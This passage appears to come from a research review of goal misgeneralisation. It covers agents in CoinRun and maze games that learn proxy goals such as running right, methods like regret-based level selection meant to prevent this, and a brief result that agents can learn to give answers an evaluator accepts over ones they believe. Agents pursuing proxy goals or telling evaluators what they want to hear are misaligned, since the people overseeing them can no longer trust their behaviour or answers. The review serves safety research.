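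Training data can also favour the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing levels, but they warn that in practice it may be misspecified in such unusual cases. Friedl and colleagues study question answering and prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal in training gives the answer the evaluator would accept, even when it believes a different one. The data are then no longer ambiguous, because the agent gets more reward by copying the evaluator's mistakes than by answering honestly. This is a specification failure rather than goal misgeneralisation, because the reward itself is wrong.

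### The same problem from an observer's side

Researchers had already studied this kind of ambiguity in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where an observer watches an agent that behaves optimally and tries to work out what reward it is pursuing. Usually, many different rewards would explain the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues cite this known difficulty and present goal misgeneralisation as a similar problem in ordinary reinforcement learning.

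Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of the difficulty, one of which is how rewards are represented. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes what is optimal, so an agent that gets 10 for a coin and one that gets 1 have the same goal in different units. A constant reward is also consistent with anything the agent does, because it makes all behaviour equally good. No observation can remove this kind of uncertainty.

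The other source is a lack of informative situations, which they call *experimental unidentifiability*. In their example, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or another square, y, may carry a smaller reward, so that the agent passes through y whenever y lies on a shortest path to x. Both explanations fit the agent's behaviour in the first grid, but moving the walls can distinguish between them. In one new layout, the agent's route reveals that y is rewarding. In another, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4.

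This second kind of uncertainty corresponds to the corridor where the coin is always on the right. Someone who watches an agent move right in that corridor cannot tell whether it is heading for the coin or the end cell, but can find out by moving the coin.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter with complete control over how actions lead from one state to another can remove this uncertainty to any desired precision. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, and halves the list of candidates in each round until the best and worst states are known. For each remaining state, the agent then repeatedly chooses between staying there for certain and taking a gamble between the best and worst states, while the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Those odds give the state's value relative to the two extremes.

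The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision. For 100 states and a precision of 1%, about 21 experiments are enough, with 7 to find the best state, 7 to find the worst, and 7 to measure all the others in parallel. Results can be poor when the environments aren't chosen this way. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid where the largest reward was 10, the best method that used observations of the agent in only one maze had an error of more than 5, on average, in some square's reward.

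The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally for one fixed reward in every environment. A trained network may not do this. For example, the maze agents sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to nearby cheese. Even where the assumption holds, these experiments take place after training, so moving the coin can show which goal an agent acts on but doesn't make its training data any less ambiguous.

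### Underspecification, and what actually emerges

Ambiguity between goals is also an instance of a general problem in machine learning. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) study systems that predict, for example, the contents of an image or a patient's risk of disease. They call a training pipeline *underspecified* if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Some of these predictors may work well on other kinds of data and others badly, and a pipeline that selects only by the ordinary test score could return either kind.

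One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns: the rate β at which infected people transmit the disease and the average time D for which they stay infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine only this difference. If it is 0.2 per day, the data fit both β = 0.3 with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 with D = 2 days. The model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 4.5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting procedure happened to start.

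They distinguish underspecification from what they call a structural failure, in which the desired predictor cannot achieve the best score in training. For example, some photographs of skin lesions contain ink marks that doctors made around growths they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the image does not show, so a system that uses the marks can outperform one that looks only at the skin. With underspecification, a predictor that works as intended is among the best in training, but the pipeline may return a different one. CoinRun with the coin always on the right is a case of underspecification, since a coin-seeking agent would have earned full reward.

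D'Amour and colleagues also show that such differences arise in practice. They built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data, using different representatives of groups of closely correlated variants. The predictors performed about equally well on people from the mostly British population used for training. Their performance varied far more on a second group, which the researchers labelled "non-British", and a predictor's rank in the first group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the second (0.135, where 1 would mean identical rankings).

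D'Amour and colleagues write that an underspecified pipeline returns an "arbitrarily chosen" predictor from the set of good ones. The choice is arbitrary in the sense that the training score does not determine it, but it need not vary from run to run. In their tests on deep networks, they identify underspecification by changing something minor, such as the random seed, and finding that the network behaves differently in new conditions. Langosco and colleagues report that the misgeneralisation in their experiments was consistent across several random seeds. The reward in CoinRun did not favour agents that went right over ones that sought the coin, so this consistency must come from the inductive bias of the networks and the training method.

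## Why training settles on one goal when several fit

Langosco and colleagues expect inductive bias to favour a proxy that is easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may be easier to learn because it uses simpler visual features, because those features suit the network and training method, or because it gives more frequent signs of progress. These are suggestions, since they ran no experiment that varied only a proxy's simplicity or only the frequency of those signs.

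### Frequent signals and simple features

Langosco and colleagues suggest frequency as one possible reason why the agent in Keys and Chests learned to collect keys. An untrained agent moving at random picks up keys more often than it opens chests, because it needs a key to open a chest. Only opening a chest earned a reward, so any effect of the keys must have been indirect. Langosco and colleagues do not specify a mechanism, but it could involve the critic, which estimates the return still to come. A key makes a later reward more likely, so the critic's estimate should rise when the agent picks one up. The training program would then make the actions that led to the key more probable, well before any chest opens.

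A difference in how often the two goals provide a signal cannot explain the result in the maze where the cheese was always in the corner, because the agent reached the cheese and the corner at the same moment, once per episode. It might explain part of the CoinRun result. The agent also touched the coin and reached the end of the level at the same moment, but an agent that treats every step to the right as progress gets a signal almost continuously.

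A preference for simpler goals fits the CoinRun result better than the maze result. An agent that runs right has to recognise obstacles, while one that fetches the coin must also find the coin in the image and work out where it is relative to the character. The difference is smaller in the maze, because the mouse has to find a route whichever goal it learns, and the simpler goal only removes the need to locate the cheese.

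The goal that is easiest to learn can differ between parts of one agent, even within a single training run. Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun critic's estimates of future reward were highest at the end wall, while the actor, which chooses the moves, had learned to go right. The actor and critic shared most of their network and learned from the same play, so the researchers concluded that the two have different inductive biases.

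### A maze with a choice of colour or shape

Langosco and colleagues built another maze in which the agent had to choose between colour and shape. In training, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line, which was placed at random so that position could not help. At test, the maze instead contained a yellow gem, which matched the line's colour, and a red diagonal line, which matched its shape.

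The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding cases where the only route to the gem ran through the red line. The standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the agent was clearly not choosing at random. It also kept its navigation skill, though it occasionally got stuck in a corner.

The 2021 version used different objects. The agent trained on a yellow gem, and at test it had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, so agents favoured colour over shape in both versions.

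Langosco and colleagues call the 2022 result goal misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines rather than gems. If the designer had wanted it to collect yellow objects, the same agent would have generalised correctly. Neither the training mazes nor common sense favours one goal over the other, whereas most people would assume that the goal in CoinRun is to get the coin.

### What the agent could see

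*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) tries to explain the preference for colour, and first reports a problem with the original maze. The program shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line vanish completely about half the time, and the gem about 20% of the time. When the objects were still visible, they covered between one and four pixels, too few to show much of a shape.

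Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore consider the original result relatively weak. However, a rough calculation suggests that visibility alone does not produce it. Suppose the two objects vanish independently, and an agent with no preference takes whichever object it can see and otherwise picks at random. It sees only the gem in 40% of levels (0.5 × 0.8) and only the line in 10% (0.5 × 0.2). It picks at random in the other half, so it ends up at the gem 65% of the time. An agent that takes the gem whenever it is visible would end up there 85% of the time, which is much closer to the observed 89%.

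To remove the problem, they built a simpler maze with a fixed size of five squares by five, no dead ends, and objects redrawn in pure colours. Training took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. In the first experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determined the network's initial weights and the training levels. They then tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels.

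Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. Several had no preference but found their way just as well. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one and tested the same agents again, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

A general preference for colour over shape cannot explain this, because a green line is no more yellow than a red one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace the behaviour to the way the network receives colour. A picture arrives as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so against a black background the objects appear as follows:

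| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | visible | visible | invisible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible | invisible |
| Red line | visible | invisible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible | invisible |

During training, an agent could find the yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. An agent that relies on the green channel cannot see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. Its apparent preference for yellow may therefore be a failure to detect the red line.

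To test this explanation, they trained 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds and let them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. If the channel matters, agents that prefer the green line to the red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They tended to, and their preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their preference between the gem and the red line.

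Shape is a likely explanation for the rest of the variation. An agent that uses only the green channel sees a green line and a yellow gem as equally bright. If it reliably chooses the line, it must be responding to something else, such as shape or size. One of the 100 agents preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. The researchers suggest that it had learned the shape and also favoured green.

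Another result does not fit their explanation. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel carries information about the line. They expected no misgeneralisation, but when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each. Both objects are visible in the red channel, so the choice of channel cannot explain the split. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they do not know how to explain it. They also warn that their small maze may be too uniform for agents to learn meaningful generalisations, and that more complex agents might have a real preference for colour or shape.

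### When the random seed decides

Some differences between seeds were rare. In a further experiment, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels. Only one agent was both highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than random movement when both lines in the maze were pure red, green or blue.

It often makes sense to say that a single trained agent "has" a goal, even if another seed would have produced a different preference. Many of these agents made the same choice in most of their 1,000 test levels, so attributing a goal to one of them helps to predict what it will do in the next level.

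Seed dependence undermines general claims about what agents learn from a given kind of training. For example, some agents trained on yellow lines in these experiments did not seek yellow objects, although all the agents had the same reward and training procedure. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of one trained network's behaviour may not hold after retraining with a different seed.

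The tests also show how easily an observer can misdescribe a goal. Nearly all the agents in the first experiment chose the gem over the red line, and many of the same agents chose the green line over the gem, so some must have seemed to follow colour in one test and shape in the other. The goal "go to whatever appears in the green channel, especially if it is a line" would fit both choices, but few people would think of it after watching only the first test.

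In CoinRun, by contrast, the failure recurred across seeds, including in the ten agents that Shah and colleagues trained. So few runs cannot rule out rare exceptions. If one training run in twenty produced a coin-seeking agent, ten runs would include none about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Still, the results suggest that CoinRun's training strongly favours going right.

How much the random seed affects which goal a network learns probably depends on whether the goals are about equally easy to learn. The red and green channels are nearly interchangeable for finding a yellow line on a black background, so small differences in the initial weights can determine which one the network uses. Running right and seeking a coin are very different tasks for a network, and if one is much easier to learn, most seeds will lead to it.

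### Whether simpler goals win

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a forum post based on a discussion at a summer school, gives a geometric reason to expect simple goals. If a network has only three weights, each possible setting of those weights is a point in three-dimensional space. If a policy works as long as one weight has the right value, the networks that carry it out form a surface. If two weights have to be right, the networks form a line. A training method that searches the space is more likely to reach the surface than the line. The post tentatively suggests that "go to the end of the level" is more like the surface, and "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level" is more like the line.

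They distinguish goals from policies. The weights encode a policy, and a simple goal can have simple or complicated policies, but they expect a complex goal to have only complex ones. They did not test any of this, and their CoinRun comparison makes their conclusion too easy to reach, because the second goal includes the first. The intended goal is just to reach the coin, which takes no more words to state than reaching the end. Any extra complexity would lie in what the network must compute.

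One commenter on the post suggested that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how much room each solution takes up. If a network first learns a rule that earns most of the reward, there may be little pressure left to learn another.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, develop the geometric idea into a mathematical theory. They analyse an idealised learner that assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates these probabilities after each episode. After n episodes, the learner favours regions of weights with a low value of

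F ≈ nG + λ log n

Here G is the regret, the amount by which a policy's average return falls short of the best possible. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures complexity. It roughly reflects how many weights, or combinations of weights, have to be right for the policy to keep working. In the room with three weights, λ is ½ for the surface and 1 for the line, provided regret grows with the square of the distance from them.

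If both policies are perfect in training, G is 0 for each and only λ matters. The probability of the simpler policy (the surface) relative to the other (the line) then grows as the square root of n, ignoring constant factors. After 10,000 episodes the simpler policy is about 100 times as probable, and its advantage keeps growing with more data of the same kind. Suppose instead that the simpler policy has a regret of 0.001 because it does worse on a few training levels. It then stays ahead only until n/log n reaches 500 (0.5 ÷ 0.001), at about 4,200 episodes. On this theory, even rare levels that distinguish the two goals eventually overturn the preference for the simpler one.

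Elliott and colleagues tested the theory in a simplified version of a cheese maze that Abdel Sadek and colleagues had used. The grid had 11 by 11 squares and no inner walls. In the main experiment, the cheese was at a random spot in 60% of training episodes and in the top left corner in the rest. Agents typically went through three stages, with sudden changes between them:

| Stage | Behaviour | Average estimate of λ |
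|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Head for the top left, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Go straight to the cheese | 329 |

At each change of stage, regret fell and the estimate of λ rose, as the theory predicts. If training had stopped during the second stage, the agent would have looked like a case of goal misgeneralisation, even though the cheese was at a random spot in most of its training episodes. Raising the discount factor from 0.98 to 0.99 made agents go directly from the first stage to the third.

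This is good evidence that training can produce simple, worse policies before complex, better ones. It is weaker evidence about ambiguous data, because each later stage earned more reward than the one before, so the experiment never tested a simple goal against a complex one that earned the same reward. Elliott and colleagues also say that nobody has yet worked out how their idealised learner relates to the step-by-step weight adjustments of ordinary training.

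### Goals left over from earlier training

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) gives some support to the suggestion that order matters. Brown and Young trained 12 agents in small mazes, each to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of each agent to reach a second object, for a total of 108 agents. As in the yellow-line maze, the first stage of training did not settle whether colour or shape mattered.

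To measure preferences, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They did this 100 times for each of 276 pairs. For each agent, they then gave every object a score, similar to a chess rating, and used the scores to predict choices within pairs they had left out of the calculation. The predictions of which object the agent chose more often were correct for 89.73% of those pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Most choices therefore followed a fairly consistent ranking, although the agents' training had not required one.

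Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found. The size of the objects may explain the difference. Each square of the maze took up 16 by 16 pixels in the agent's view, so shapes were easy to see, whereas an object in the original yellow-line maze might cover a single pixel. The networks and colours were also different. In a model that Brown and Young fitted to a larger set of 298 agents in the new mazes, the cross had the strongest influence of any feature, but red and blue both had more influence than the diamond. Black had little influence, perhaps because the walls were also black.

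After a second stage of training on an object with a different colour and shape, agents still tended to seek the colour or shape of their first object. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents' preference for that feature grew stronger, and they learned less about the second object's new feature. For example, an agent that has learned to seek red crosses and then trains on red rings can already find the rings by their colour, so it has less reason to learn their shape. Reversing the order of the two objects could change the agents' final preferences considerably.

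But order explained only a small part of the variation. A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages predicted preferences nearly as well as the full model. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, the full model also predicted the choices of agents with two, so preferences depended on training history in a fairly regular way. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history, so when an agent's choices differ from the prediction, the cause could be an error in the model or the agent's random seed.

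## Adding training levels that tell the goals apart

When two goals earn the same reward in training, inductive bias decides which one the agent learns. Agents can also learn a proxy goal when some training levels favour the intended goal. Researchers have tested this by adding such levels in varying numbers. In CoinRun, a small share was enough to prevent the failure, but in some mazes agents still learned the proxy goal after training with thousands of these levels.

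### Moved coins in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin was placed randomly during training. Agents trained with a randomly placed coin in 2% of levels ran past the coin to the end of the level far less often than agents trained without any such levels. Raising the percentage reduced this failure further. If these runs used the researchers' standard set of 100,000 levels, 2% is 2,000 levels.

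By the earlier estimate, ignoring the coin in those levels would lower an agent's success rate by less than one percentage point, so even a small difference in reward can change what an agent learns.

Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of the coin's positions. They found that agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level did well in tests with coins anywhere. They call this mild diversity, but only the range was mild, because the change affected a large share of the levels. Their program chose positions in steps of 10% of the level's length. If it chose evenly among 80%, 90% and 100%, the coin was short of the end in two thirds of the training levels.

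The layout of the game may explain why coins near the end taught the agents to collect coins near the start. The character starts at the far left, so every coin lies on its way right. An agent that runs right and takes any coin that comes into view will do well wherever the coin is, and coins in the last fifth of the level are enough to teach this behaviour. These tests therefore cannot distinguish such an agent from one that would look for a coin in any direction. A level that started the character in the middle, with the coin out of view to its left, could distinguish them.

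Critics can reasonably take both experiments as evidence that the original failure depended on a gap in the training data, but the experiments don't show that the original agent had no goal. Training on different levels produces a different network, and that network behaving well doesn't change how the first one behaves. The description "it is heading right" still predicts what the original agent will do next.

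### Cheese near the corner

The proxy was harder to remove in the maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner, and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. When tested with the cheese anywhere in the maze, agents trained on larger regions did better, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner was no longer a perfect guide to the cheese.

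Having too few distinguishing levels cannot explain the result. If the cheese were equally likely to be on any square of a five-by-five block, it would be away from the corner in 96% of mazes. But an agent would still be rewarded in these mazes for the habit that Mini and colleagues observed, which was to go to the upper right and take any cheese nearby.

In CoinRun, an agent that runs right and takes nearby coins will pass every coin in the test, but a maze agent that heads for the upper right will move away from much of the cheese.

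### How many distinguishing levels it takes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels over a much wider range, from 0.001% to 10%. They built three games in which a mouse moves through a maze of 13 by 13 squares. For each game, they wrote one generator for mostly non-distinguishing levels and another for mostly distinguishing ones, and trained agents on different mixes of the two. They then tested the agents on levels from the second generator.

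| Game | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share at which ordinary training avoided the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

"Ordinary training" here means training on levels drawn at random from the fixed mixture. In Cheese in the Corner, it produced agents that went to the corner even when 1% of levels came from the second generator, which puts the cheese anywhere. A run of 200 million steps uses about 1.6 million levels, because the program draws 256 new ones in every round of 32,768 steps. The agents therefore trained on about 16,000 levels from the second generator without learning to seek the cheese reliably.

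To check that the agents had pursued the wrong goal rather than lacked skill, the researchers also tested them on non-distinguishing levels, where the agents did well. They then scored the agents' behaviour on distinguishing levels as if the reward were for reaching the corner or the dish. The agents that collected little cheese scored highly, so they could still navigate the maze.

In the 1% run, thousands of levels gave the agent less reward for going to the corner than for going to the cheese, so the criticism that nothing in training made the proxy wrong does not apply. These levels were still too rare to change the policy.

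The share of distinguishing levels needed also depends on how the agent receives its observations. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent gets a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of thing. The researchers marked the cheese in one grid but the dish in six identical ones, to make the dish easier to learn. When they used only one grid for the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Adding grids made goal misgeneralisation much more common, although the mazes and rewards stayed the same.

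This is direct evidence that inductive bias affects how much disambiguating data an agent needs. The 1% figure for Cheese on a Dish therefore depends partly on the choice of six grids. Comparisons between games need the same caution. Langosco and colleagues saw a large improvement at 2% in CoinRun, while Cheese in the Corner needed about 10%, but the two experiments differ in what the agent observes (pixel images or stacks of grids), in their levels, and in how far pursuing the proxy takes the agent from the intended goal.

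Longer training can partly make up for a shortage of distinguishing levels. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents gradually stopped misgeneralising as training continued beyond 200 million steps. With smaller shares, the gains diminished. Even after 1,500 million steps, ordinary training did not match what most of the regret-based methods described below achieved in 200 million.

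Some agents succeed only partly, seeking the cheese in some places but not others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one agent from each training set-up on a single maze layout with a fixed starting point, placing the cheese on each of 122 squares in turn. Agents trained with larger shares of distinguishing levels collected the cheese from more squares. Some also had blind spots, where they failed to collect it. Like the agents that Mini and colleagues studied, such agents can't be described as pursuing only the cheese or only the corner.

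### Training against the worst levels

Waiting for rare levels to come up at random is inefficient. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose selecting the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Regret is the shortfall between the agent's average return on a level and the best possible average return. In the five-cell corridor, an agent that always goes right has a regret of 1 when the coin is on the left and 0 when it is on the right.

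In minimax-regret training, a program called the *adversary* chooses the training levels. It looks for a mixture of levels that maximises the agent's average regret, while the agent learns to minimise its regret on that mixture. If the agent always goes right, the adversary chooses only levels with the coin on the left. If the agent has learned to fetch the coin except when the walls are blue, the adversary chooses blue-walled corridors with the coin on the left. Nobody has to specify the proxy in advance, because pursuing any wrong goal produces regret.

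The adversary should maximise regret rather than minimise the agent's return. The lowest returns come from mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, and the agent learns nothing from them. The best possible return in these mazes is 0, so every policy has zero regret there and maximising regret does not favour them. The researchers also tried an adversary that minimised return in Cheese in the Corner. For most training mixtures, about 80% of the levels it stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary corner levels. The resulting agents did badly even on levels where the goals did not conflict.

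Theorem 2 guarantees that if training finds a policy whose worst-case regret is within a tolerance ε of the minimum possible, the policy's average return in deployment is within ε of the best possible. This holds whatever share of the original training levels was distinguishing.

The proof has three steps:

1. The deployment levels are one of the mixtures that the adversary could have chosen, so the agent's regret in deployment is no larger than its worst-case regret.
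2. An agent that sees the whole level can follow the best policy for each one, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0.
3. The agent's worst-case regret is therefore at most ε, and so is its regret in deployment.

When the coin is on the left in 2% of the corridor's training levels, an agent that always goes right passes the ordinary standard with a tolerance of 0.05. Its worst-case regret is 1, so it fails the minimax standard. Any agent that meets the minimax standard with the same tolerance earns at least 0.95 on average in deployment.

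The proof does not use the proxy goal, so it also covers capability failures, because an agent that gets stuck in some levels has high regret there too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a converse: a policy within ε of the best return under every mixture of levels also meets the minimax standard.

However, the guarantee depends on the adversary finding the worst mixture. If the adversary's choice falls short of the worst possible regret by up to η, the bound on the agent's loss in deployment grows from ε to ε + η. The deployment levels must also be among those the adversary can choose, and the reward must be correct in them. For example, an adversary that can move walls and cheese does not protect against a change that its level format cannot express. Shah and colleagues consider it a core difficulty for any method that relies on more diverse training to anticipate all the relevant kinds of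 variety before deployment.

The bound also weakens when the agent cannot see the whole level. Suppose the coin in the corridor is invisible. An agent that always goes right has a regret of 1 if the coin is on the left, as does an agent that always goes left if the coin is on the right. The minimax policy is to choose an end at random, with a regret of ½ in either case. If the coin is on the right in every deployment level, this policy earns only ½, while always going right would earn 1. This matters for CoinRun, where the agent sees only part of the level at a time.

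### Replaying and editing levels

Practical methods approximate the adversary with a store of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two, called *prioritised level replay* and ACCEL, a version that also edits levels. Level replay alternates between two kinds of round:

1. In about two thirds of the rounds, the program draws new levels from the fixed training mixture and lets the agent play them, but doesn't adjust its weights. It estimates the agent's regret in each level and keeps the levels with the highest estimates, up to 4,096 in all.
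2. In the other third, it trains the agent on levels from the store and updates the estimates.

An agent that heads for the corner has little regret when the cheese is there, so most corner levels soon drop out of the store. Levels with the cheese elsewhere stay, and the agent trains on them repeatedly until it learns to collect the cheese.

The editing method also makes altered copies of levels just used for training. In the main experiments, each copy had 12 random changes, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. The edits could not move the cheese away from the corner, but they could turn one rare level that tells the goals apart into many similar ones.

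Both methods generally increased the share of distinguishing levels in training and prevented the failure at shares where ordinary training did not. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods generalised correctly when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the original mixture, and some did so with fewer. The best results came from the editing method when the researchers supplied the exact best return for each level, computed with a shortest-path algorithm. This combination was highly robust in all three games, even when the share was 0.001%. At that share, a run on Cheese in the Corner would draw only about 16 distinguishing levels from the original mixture, by the same rough count as before.

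The success at 0.001% is good evidence that the agents are able to learn the intended goal, even though they learn the proxy in ordinary training. With the same kind of network and the same number of training steps, they learned to seek the cheese once the program gave the rare levels enough weight. Estimating regret required extra play, which roughly doubled the running time, from 40 minutes to 80 in the two cheese games.

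Replay could not help when the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels. The editing method still succeeded in this case when the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese or changed the numbers of keys and chests. These edits created the missing levels, in which the reward depended on which goal the agent pursued, so the method did not learn the intended goal from ambiguous data.

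### When regret is badly estimated

Outside simple mazes, researchers usually can't compute the best possible return for each level. The more realistic versions of both methods therefore used the highest return earned on that level during training instead, and subtracted the agent's latest average return from it. This estimate is too low if no attempt at the level has gone well.

That happened in Keys and Chests, where a distinguishing level has 10 keys but only 3 chests, so an agent is unlikely to open all the chests quickly by luck. Suppose that no attempt at such a level has opened more than one chest, and that the current agent always opens one and then goes after keys. The estimated regret is about 0, because the agent matches the best result so far. The true regret is about 2, because a good policy would open all three chests. The adversary then has no incentive to keep the level, even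 though the agent could learn a great deal from it.

With this estimate, the editing method did worse in Keys and Chests than both ordinary training and level replay. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that it did worse than level replay because its greater flexibility made it more susceptible to the biased estimates. The same method did well with the exact best returns, so the failure is a problem with how regret was estimated and does not contradict Theorem 2. However, an adversary in a complicated environment would face the same problem, since high returns there are just as hard to find by chance.

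### New levels without rewards

All the methods so far reward the agent in the distinguishing levels. Armstrong and colleagues tried to avoid this in CoinRun with an agent called ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"). ACE first trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. Then, without receiving any reward, it explored 50 levels with the coin moved, mainly going right, and recorded images from the first 50 steps of each.

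The algorithm compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from the original training and produced two candidate reward functions. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end, and the other rewarded reaching the coin. Both fitted the original rewards, but they gave different values to some of the new images.

The researchers used the candidates in two ways. A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two. For the other agent, a human would look at two pictures, one typical of high scores under each candidate, and pick the one that showed the intended goal. That agent then trained for 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, with the chosen candidate as its reward. The table compares both with the ordinary agent and the script described earlier:

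| Player | Levels in which it took the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, candidate chosen by a human | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues call the last result more than a fourfold improvement on the ordinary agent. They first subtract the script's score from both, which leaves 16.20 points against 3.63. The agent's success rate at taking the coin was about 13 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent's, but it still failed to take the coin in 28% of the levels.

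The gain probably comes more from a change of goal than from extra practice. The additional 100,000 steps are 0.05% of the 200 million in the original training. The agent also turned back for a coin in a level where the ordinary agent kept jumping against the wall. Comparing it with an ordinary agent given the same extra steps and rewarded for going right would have given stronger evidence.

Others also can't fully verify the work, because the algorithm is proprietary and the paper only outlines how it finds the candidates. Armstrong works for the company behind the algorithm. The paper predicts that the method will solve many other cases of goal misgeneralisation, but the experiment covers only one game, with two candidates that people had already identified.

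When agents train on moved coins in the ordinary way, the levels show that the coin and the right-hand end are different things, and the game's reward function indicates which one the designers want. The ACE experiment is still useful because it separates these two steps. Seeing a moved coin was enough to discover the difference, but the intended goal had to be identified by a human choosing between two pictures, which provided a single bit of information.

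Without the human's choice, the agent can only compromise between the candidate goals, and how well that works depends on the environment. In CoinRun, an agent can often take a coin without straying far from its route to the right. In the corridor with the coin on the left, each end scores 1 under one candidate goal and 0 under the other. Each end therefore averages ½ across the two goals, so a prudent agent has no reason to prefer the coin.

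### Asking when the goals diverge

An agent that cannot compromise could ask for help instead. Shah and colleagues suggest that an agent keep all the functions that fit the training data, rather than just one, and defer to a human when their outputs differ. In the corridor, such an agent would go right without asking as long as the coin was on the right, and ask the first time the coin appeared on the left.

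An agent may be too cautious if it acts only when all the candidate goals lead to the same action. At least one will nearly always lead to a different action, because the candidates can include contrived goals that fit the training data. Weighting the candidates by plausibility keeps the agent from constantly asking questions, but its behaviour then depends heavily on the weights the designers chose at the start. If reaching the right-hand end gets nearly all the weight because it is the simpler goal, the agent will run past the coin without asking.

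This kind of help matters most when every level available before deployment is ambiguous, because an adversary choosing among those levels can't find one that tells the goals apart. For that case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite Trinh and colleagues (2024), who study agents that detect unfamiliar situations and can ask an expert what to do, but are penalised for asking. Detecting that a level is unfamiliar is easier than listing the goals that might conflict in it, but it doesn't show whether the unfamiliar feature matters. A CoinRun agent that asked about every new background colour would use up the expert's time on levels where fetching the coin and running right still require the same moves.

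## Gridworld, imitation and language-model examples

In CoinRun and the mazes, an agent learns to play a game through reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues wanted a definition of goal misgeneralisation that applied to any learning system, and illustrated it with five main examples, two of which involve language models. In some examples the training data fit the intended goal and the proxy goal equally well, but in others the data contained some evidence against the proxy.

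### A definition for any learning system

According to Shah and colleagues, goal misgeneralisation occurs when three things are true of a system in a new setting:

1. The system is capable of achieving the intended goal.
2. Its behaviour does not fit the intended goal.
3. Its behaviour does fit some other goal.

A system's behaviour fits a goal if it performs the corresponding task well without further adjustment. Being capable of a task is a weaker condition. A system is capable of a task if someone could tune it to do the task well, for example by rewording a prompt or training it on a little more data, more quickly than they could teach it from scratch. The researchers call this account of capability provisional. They require capability because a system that lacks the skills for the intended goal has a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralisation.

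In the simplest example, which involves no neural network, an assistant learns to book flights for a user called Alice by finding a formula that predicts her past choices. The formula scores each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops, and whether it flies at night (1 or 0). Alice's weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The assistant happens to settle on 1, −5 and 2, so it avoids stops but favours expensive night flights.

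The table shows one of the two choices in the training data, followed by a hypothetical new choice:

| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training: cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 (best) | 9 (best) |
| Training: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
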